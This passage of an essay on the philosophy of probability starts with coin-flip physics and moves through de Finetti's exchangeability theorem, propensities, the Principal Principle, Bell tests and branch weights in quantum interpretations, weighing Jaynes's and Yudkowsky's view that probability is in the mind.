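The same physics explains why the proportion of heads is so close to one half even though nothing in the flight is random. Suppose a coin starts heads up, spends half a second in the air and doesn't wobble. If it spins at 38 turns per second, it makes 19 turns and lands heads. At 39 turns per second it makes 19½ and lands tails, and at 40 it makes 20 and lands heads. Heads and tails therefore alternate in narrow bands of spin rate, each one turn per second wide.

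Nobody can control their thumb that finely. If a person's spin rates vary smoothly over many bands, each heads band has a tails band beside it that contains nearly as many flips, so about half the flips land heads. The shape of the distribution hardly matters. If the rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one turn a second, the proportion of heads can't differ from one half by more than about 0.005, wherever the curve is centred. Someone who could cut the standard deviation to a fifth of a turn a second, and centre the curve on a heads band, would get heads about 99 per cent of the time. Real flips vary in speed and height as well as spin, which divides the possibilities still more finely. A commenter on the original post described Jaynes's picture as a pattern of tiny black and white regions that looks grey to anyone who can't measure the launch precisely.

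A Bayesian can use this result to partly answer the charge that priors are arbitrary. Two people may disagree widely about how fast a coin will spin, but both should have a credence in heads very near 0.5 unless one of them can narrow the rate down to about one band. The figure depends on information, as Yudkowsky argued. It is 0.500 for someone who knows nothing about the flip, 0.508 for someone who has seen the coin start heads up, and perhaps 0.6 for someone who also recognises the person flipping it. According to Bartoš and colleagues, a person who knew the starting side and bet a dollar on each of 1,000 flips would gain about $16 on average.

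Frequentists can fairly reply that the $16 comes from how often the coins landed on their starting side. Almost everyone had a credence of 0.5 in that side, yet the coins landed on it more than half the time. Researchers found the excess by counting, and the way thumbs move explains it. The spread of launch speeds across real flips is also a fact about people's hands, whatever anyone thinks of it. Jaynes could accept all this, because he already held that frequencies are facts about the world. The experiment gives him no reason to call them probabilities, but it does show why a theory of credences needs them.

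Bartoš and colleagues used Bayesian statistics and obtained a range of 0.506 to 0.509 for the overall proportion, almost the same as Neyman's confidence interval. With this much data and a flat prior, Bayesians and frequentists disagree only about what the range means.

### De Finetti's unknown coin

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that all probabilities are credences, explained how a person can learn from frequencies without believing in physical chances. Imagine two people about to watch the same coin. One is certain that it is fair. The other has no idea of its bias and treats every long-run proportion of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. Both have a credence of 1/2 in heads on the first flip. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the first person still has a credence of 1/2, while the second has moved to 2/3. With a uniform prior, the rule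 after k heads in n flips is

P(next flip is heads) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

which here gives 8/12. The number 1/2 therefore leaves out much of what each person believes, including how readily they would change their mind.

For the second person, each flip is evidence about the next, so the flips are not independent. But the order of heads and tails doesn't change the probability they give a sequence. They give heads–heads–tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and heads–tails–heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/12. De Finetti called beliefs exchangeable if they give every reordering of a sequence the same probability.

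He proved that if someone's credences about an endless sequence of flips are exchangeable, there is exactly one way of distributing weight over the possible values of p, from 0 to 1, that reproduces all of them. For any particular sequence of n flips with k heads,

P(sequence) = ∫ p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) dμ(p)

where μ is the distribution of weight. This is the calculation that a believer in physical chance would make if they thought the coin had a fixed but unknown chance p of heads and used μ as their prior. The two also learn from new flips in the same way. Moreover, a person with exchangeable beliefs must be certain that the proportion of heads will settle down somewhere, and μ gives their credences about where. Von Mises had to assume a limit. De Finetti derived the expectation of one from a symmetry in belief.

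The theorem holds only for infinite sequences. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn holding one red and one blue. Red–blue and blue–red each have a probability of 1/2, so the beliefs are exchangeable. But no distribution of weight in the formula fits them, because ruling out two reds requires all the weight to be on p = 0, while ruling out two blues requires it all to be on p = 1. The formula is nearly right when the draws are a small part of a long series. With 50 balls of each colour, the probability of drawing two reds in two draws is 0.2475, compared with 0.25 for independent draws with a fixed chance of one half.

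*Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni, January 2025) uses the theorem to extend Yudkowsky's argument, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms. People commonly say that they are uncertain about a coin's true chance of heads, which seems to imply that such a chance exists. The paper argues that exchangeable beliefs about the flips support the same statistical reasoning without that assumption. When a doctor gives a treatment a 60 per cent chance of success, she need not be describing a hidden property of the treatment. She may have begun by treating patients' outcomes as exchangeable and then seen enough of them for her beliefs about the long-run success rate to concentrate near 0.6.

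This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that statistics presupposes physical chances, but it doesn't explain why a person should have exchangeable beliefs in the first place. In the coin-flip experiment, each flip began from the side on which the last one had landed. Given a 0.508 tendency to repeat, and a first flip that starts heads up, heads–heads–tails–tails is about 7 per cent more probable than heads–tails–heads–tails, although both contain two heads. Someone who knew about the wobble and the procedure should not treat the order of heads and tails as irrelevant. They might treat "same side" and "other side" as exchangeable instead, until they learned that the bias fades with practice. Whether exchangeable beliefs are sensible therefore depends on facts about the flips, even though the symmetry is in the mind.

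Someone who believes in physical chance would say that it is sensible to treat the order of the flips as irrelevant when the set-up has the same chance of heads every time. De Finetti's theorem doesn't refute this, since it shows that describing the flips with or without physical chances leads to the same predictions. A commenter on the 2025 post objected that being able to think of something in one way does not mean having to. The post's writers accept the point. They lean towards thinking that physical chances don't exist, but say the theorem shows only that standard statistical reasoning can manage without them, and they leave quantum theory as an open case.

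## The case for physical chance, and the quantum question

De Finetti's theorem leaves open whether the world contains chances as well as credences. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that it does, and ascribed these chances, which he called propensities, to the whole experimental set-up. He imagined a long series of throws of a loaded die that shows a six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. A quarter of the results are sixes, yet anyone who knows about the fair die will give a six on one of its throws a probability of 1/6. Popper concluded that the probability comes from the conditions of the throw. A frequentist can put the fair throws in a separate class, but only because the die is different, and doing so more or less concedes Popper's conclusion.

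On this view, frequencies are evidence of a chance but are not the chance itself. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) says that propensity theorists consider chance incompatible with determinism, because if something already fixes the outcome, there cannot also be a 0.7 tendency for it to occur.

A propensity doesn't by itself tell anyone what to believe. The philosopher David Lewis supplied the link in 1980 with what he called the Principal Principle, which says that credence should match known chance:

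credence in A, given that the chance of A is x = x

The principle has an exception for people with better information, such as someone who has already seen the result.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.7 or 0.3, and a person finds the two equally credible. The principle gives them a credence in heads of 0.5, as with Yudkowsky's biased coin, although they know that the chance isn't 0.5. They then see 7 heads in 10 flips. That result is (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30, times as probable if the chance is 0.7, so they become 97 per cent sure of the higher figure, and their credence in heads on the next flip rises to about 0.69. The coin's chance of heads is the same throughout. The calculation uses both credence and chance, and doesn't require rejecting either.

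Jaynes thought his urn example would have defeated Popper at once, since a later draw cannot affect an earlier one. But Lewis's principle doesn't require every conditional probability to be a propensity. The chances are of later draws given earlier ones, and Bayes's theorem turns them into credences about the earlier draws.

### Is chance an unneeded extra?

In a comment on *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, the LessWrong user TAG made the general objection that asking whether probability is in the map or in the territory leaves out the answer "both", and traced the mistake to Yudkowsky's essay. TAG argued that evidence for credences counts against chances only if the two are incompatible, which nobody has shown. A commenter on Yudkowsky's own post argued similarly that people would have credences whether or not the universe contained chances, so we can't infer from the usefulness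 of credences which kind of universe we live in.

Subjectivists reply that if exchangeable credences lead to the same predictions, the simpler theory leaves chances out. TAG doubts that simplicity helps, because which theory seems simpler depends on what one already assumes. Someone who assumes determinism sees chance as an addition, while someone who assumes randomness sees every deterministic law as an addition.

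An example from Steeger and Read's *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms* illustrates the reply. A factory makes cubic boxes with sides of 4 to 5 centimetres. Treating all side lengths as equally likely gives an estimated side of 4.5 centimetres, while treating all face areas as equally likely gives an estimated area of 20.5 square centimetres, and no cube has both. Suppose we then learn that the factory cuts one rod with an imprecise machine and copies it eleven times to make the frame. Steeger and Read take the chances to depend on how the cutter behaves. A subjectivist can use the same information about the cutter without calling anything a chance.

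The reply works well here, and for coins, because a further physical explanation accounts for the frequencies. It is much weaker if some process has a stable frequency that nothing further explains. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, contrasts an election forecast, which may be only somebody's opinion, with the statement that a neutron has a 50 per cent chance of decaying in the next 608 seconds. Whether anything further explains the neutron's chance of decaying is a question for physics.

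Jaynes's favourite physical case was thermodynamics, where the evidence is mixed. Sugar in water spreads from where it is concentrated to where it is dilute, although the water knocks each molecule left as often as right, so the best forecast for any molecule is no movement. Jaynes recovered the flow by asking where a molecule had come from. If 110 molecules lie to the left of a spot and 90 to the right, and each is equally likely to step either way, about 55 will arrive from the left and 45 from the right. A molecule found there therefore probably came from the crowded side. Using Bayes's theorem, he derived Einstein's formula for the rate of diffusion, and the direction of the flow came from prior information rather than the dynamics. But that prior information is a count of real molecules, so the example is better evidence that inference is useful than that physical frequencies don't exist.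 Jaynes also interpreted entropy, which never falls in a closed system according to the second law, as an observer's uncertainty about the exact state of the molecules. In *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, Shalizi shows that entropy would then fall or stay level if the observer updated by Bayes's theorem, because reversible laws of motion leave the uncertainty unchanged and each new measurement reduces it on average. Jaynes avoided this by recalculating from the latest measurement and ignoring earlier ones, which Shalizi considers incoherent. Shalizi would rather stop equating entropy with uncertainty, and points out that a subjectivist about probability can do so too.

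### Events without causes

Quantum theory gives each possible result of a measurement an amplitude, a number that may be negative or complex. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude's size. *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes, 2026) reports that experiments have confirmed predictions based on this rule to as many as 13 decimal places. The standard theory contains nothing beyond these probabilities to determine which result occurs.

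Jaynes accused physicists who concluded that quantum events have no cause of the mind projection fallacy, since experiments can fail to find a cause but can't prove there is none. He added that when asked how hard they looked, these physicists say they didn't look, because quantum theory implies there is nothing to find. He sided with Einstein, who regarded quantum theory as an incomplete description that a better theory would complete.

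He was right about what an experiment can demonstrate, but the point applies equally to determinism, since no experiment could show that every event has a cause. Evidence can still favour one side, because failing to find a cause after a long and competent search is some reason to think there isn't one.

The simplest way to fill in the theory does fail. It gives every atom an ordinary position and path, and treats the amplitudes as only a record of what we don't know about them. Wallace explains why this fails with an experiment in which atoms pass through a barrier with two slits. Suppose each slit contributes an amplitude of 0.1 at a certain spot on the screen beyond. With one slit open, an atom reaches the spot with a probability of 0.01. With both open, the amplitudes add to 0.2 and the probability is 0.04, not 0.02. At another spot the amplitudes are 0.1 and −0.1, so opening the second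 slit stops atoms from arriving at all. Ignorance of which slit an atom used couldn't produce these results. If atoms have definite paths, something that depends on both slits must guide them.

### What Bell tests rule out

The physicist John Bell found a test for a much wider class of hidden causes in 1964. In the version that most experiments use, a source sends two particles to two distant laboratories. Each laboratory chooses one of two detector settings at the last moment and records +1 or −1. Suppose that hidden causes fix the results, and that nothing done in one laboratory affects the other. Each pair then carries four definite answers, A₁ and A₂ for the two settings in one laboratory and B₁ and B₂ for the two in the other. Combine them as follows:

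S = A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂)

If B₁ and B₂ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Every pair therefore has an S of 2 or −2, so the average over many pairs lies between −2 and 2. Experimenters can't measure all four answers on one pair, but they can estimate the average of each product from the pairs on which they measured it, as long as the hidden causes don't influence the choice of settings.

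Quantum theory predicts that S can exceed the limit in size. For one kind of linked pair, the probability that both detectors read "up" is ½ sin²(θ/2), where θ is the angle between them, and the probability that both read "down" is the same. The average product is then −cos θ. If one laboratory's detector is set to 0° or 90° and the other's to 45° or −45°, the angle between them is 45° in three of the four combinations and 135° in the last. The average of S is therefore −2√2, which has a magnitude of about 2.83.

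Early experiments agreed with quantum theory but left two loopholes. Detectors that missed most of the particles might have caught an unrepresentative sample, or a signal might have had time to pass between the laboratories. In 2015 a team at Delft University of Technology closed both loopholes in one experiment, using electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. They recorded a result in every trial and finished each measurement before light could have crossed the gap. Over 245 trials, S was 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20. In 196 of those trials, or 80 per cent, the pair of results was of the kind that raises S. Local hidden causes would produce such pairs in at most 75 per cent of trials on average, and the probability of their producing 196 or more by chance is about 0.04. Experiments with photons, published later that year, put the corresponding probability far below one in a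 million.

These results rule out hidden causes that act locally, but not determinism, because a deterministic theory can reproduce them if one laboratory can instantly affect the other. They also rule out one kind of physical chance, in which each particle carries its own propensities that respond only to the nearby detector, because the average would again be no larger than 2. Anyone who believes in propensities has to assign them to the whole arrangement, including both laboratories.

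Jaynes rejected Bell's argument because he thought Bell had confused inference with influence. Learning the result in one laboratory properly changes one's credence about the result in the other, even if nothing passes between them. In his view, the product rule of probability therefore requires each result to appear in the calculation for the other, and Bell had left it out. *On Bell-Like Inequalities for Testing Local Realism* (2014) replies that Bell left it out because of a physical hypothesis, not a mistake in probability theory. The hypothesis is that the distant result adds no information once the complete hidden state is known. In *Time, Finite Statistics, and Bell's Fifth Position*, the statistician Richard Gill suspects that Jaynes was so sure such puzzles come from muddled thinking that he never tried to follow the argument. Potvin, in *Influence and Inference in Bell's Theorem*,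 also finds Bell's reasoning sound.

The derivation above makes the same point more directly, because it contains no conditional probabilities that could be misread. It also answers Jaynes's other suggestion, that the hidden causes might oscillate over time, because each pair still has four answers at the moment of measurement, however the causes vary. Jaynes seems not to have been certain. At the same meeting, his colleague Steve Gull presented a theorem that no one can program two independently running computers to imitate the quantum results, and Jaynes asked for a year to look for its hidden assumptions.

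### Four places to put the probability

A commenter called Sudeep objected to *Probability is in the Mind* on the grounds that quantum theory makes uncertainty part of nature. Yudkowsky called this a common misconception. He relied on the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. In it, all the possible results occur, each in its own branch of the world with a version of the observer who sees it. Yudkowsky held that this process is entirely deterministic, and that observers feel uncertain only because they can't tell in advance which version they will be. He added that other interpretations don't make any sense.

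Several commenters objected to that last claim. One pointed out that physicists only ever observe a single branch, so the existence of the others is an inference, not a fact. Another agreed that collapse, the idea that measurement abruptly removes all results but one, is an ugly addition to physics, but noted that some single-world theories do without it. Yudkowsky's case against collapse doesn't apply to those theories.

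Yudkowsky's preference for many worlds has serious support. Wallace argues that many worlds is just unmodified quantum theory applied to observers as well as atoms. Rival interpretations give different accounts of where probability comes from.

| Theory | What happens in a measurement | Where the probability is |
|---|---|---|
| Many worlds | Every result occurs, each in its own branch | In the branch weights or in observers' uncertainty, depending on whom one asks |
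| Bohm's theory | One result occurs, fixed by the particles' exact starting positions | In ignorance of those positions |
| GRW | One result occurs, through a random collapse | In a law of nature |
| QBism | An agent has a new experience | In the agent's credences |

David Bohm's 1952 theory gives particles definite positions at all times and a wave that guides them. It is consistent with Bell's theorem because the wave links distant particles instantly. Of the four, it comes closest to what Jaynes wanted, since anyone who knew every position could predict every result. But it still requires the starting positions to be distributed according to the Born rule, and that distribution is a fact about the world, much like the spread of launch speeds in coin flips.

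GRW is named after the physicists Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, who published it in 1986. In their theory, each particle spontaneously collapses to a definite place at random, on average about once in 300 million years. A single atom therefore almost never collapses, but in an object of 10²³ particles about ten million collapse every second, which keeps tables and cats in one place. Observers play no part in this. The fundamental law includes the probabilities of a collapse here or there, and someone who knew everything about the present would still need them to predict what happens next.

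*Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* concedes this. It considers GRW the most promising theory with real chances in it, and its follow-up comments say that anyone who gives such theories some credence should not rule out chance as part of the world. A determined subjectivist could still treat the law as a recipe for forming credences, but would then have to explain why this recipe works better than others, and under GRW there is no deeper mechanism to appeal to.

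Physicists can test GRW, because collapses would jolt charged particles and make matter give off faint X-rays. In 2025 the team that runs XENONnT, a dark-matter detector in Italy, reported no sign of these X-rays. Their results ruled out the values originally proposed for the strength and range of collapse in the simplest form of continuous spontaneous localisation, a close relative of GRW. Collapse theories are the best-known way of putting chance into the laws of physics. Wallace notes that experiments have already eliminated many of them, and thinks that the coming decades may either eliminate the rest or vindicate one.

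QBism, by contrast, treats the quantum state as an agent's beliefs about what they will experience. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who held a similar view, found it strange to put probability in the map and the quantum state in the territory. Suppose one person thinks a particle's spin is equally likely to be up or down, while another thinks it is equally likely to be left or right. Both predict even odds for any measurement of the particle. Anyone who thinks the state is real must count these as different beliefs about the world, although no measurement of the particle could favour either. Another commenter answered that the person who prepared the particle might know which was true.

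QBists agree with Jaynes that probabilities are credences, but disagree with him about what lies behind them. *A Critical, But Hopefully Cordial, QBist Reply to Ballentine* (2023) rejects both Jaynes's version of Bayesian probability and his critique of Bell. Wallace objects that QBism can't explain ordinary successes of physics, such as the energy levels of hydrogen, because it leaves largely unspecified what the beliefs are about. He objects similarly to Bohm's theory and GRW, which match quantum predictions for slow particles but have no satisfactory extension to quantum field theory, the basis of most modern physics.

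### Are branch weights chances?

Defenders of many worlds disagree about whether it keeps probability in the mind, as it was supposed to. Each branch has a weight, the squared size of its amplitude. Wallace holds that these weights are the objective probabilities philosophers have long been looking for. If he is right, the neutron's 50 per cent probability is part of the physical world, as its mass is.

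The weights can't come from counting branches. Suppose a measurement has two results with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and someone repeats it ten times. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 12 per cent contain the heavier result exactly seven times, but those sequences carry 27 per cent of the weight. Experimental results match the weights rather than the branch count. Besides, Wallace says, the number of branches isn't well defined, since there may be 100 of them in a description at one scale and 10,000 at a finer one.

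Adlam and Barandes deny that the branch weights are probabilities of anything. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, then 43 per cent is a fraction, and it becomes a probability only when somebody draws a marble. Many worlds has no such draw, because all the branches exist and nothing selects one. They also think the theory can't just add the Born rule as an axiom, because branches are derived from its basic ingredients, and an axiom can't simply assign properties to something derived.

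The usual reply is that an observer who has made a measurement but not yet looked at the result can sensibly wonder which branch they are in. The observer can then have a credence about this, but that doesn't explain why the credence should match the weights. Defenders often begin with symmetry. If two branches have equal weights, an observer has no reason to favour either. If the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, a further event can split the heavier branch in two, which leaves three equal branches, two of which share the heavier branch's result. Critics call such arguments circular because the methods behind them already treat weights as probabilities. Steeger and Read think the derivations need only chances of 0 and 1 at the start, to establish when branches are isolated from one another.

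In another approach, David Deutsch and Wallace argued that rational agents in a branching world must make decisions as if the weights were probabilities. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) objects that even a successful proof of this would not show that the weights are chances, and adds the Born rule as an explicit postulate instead. Steeger and Read report that some defenders of many worlds avoid the word "chance" altogether. Everett seems to have been among them. One of the 2025 post's writers notes that Everett preferred to call the weights a measure of how typical a branch is.

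Yudkowsky's reply to Sudeep therefore settles less than he thought. If the weights are chances, probabilities exist in the territory under many worlds. If they aren't, probability may stay in the mind, but he needs to explain why an observer's credences should match a physical quantity so exactly, and he doesn't try to in his comment.
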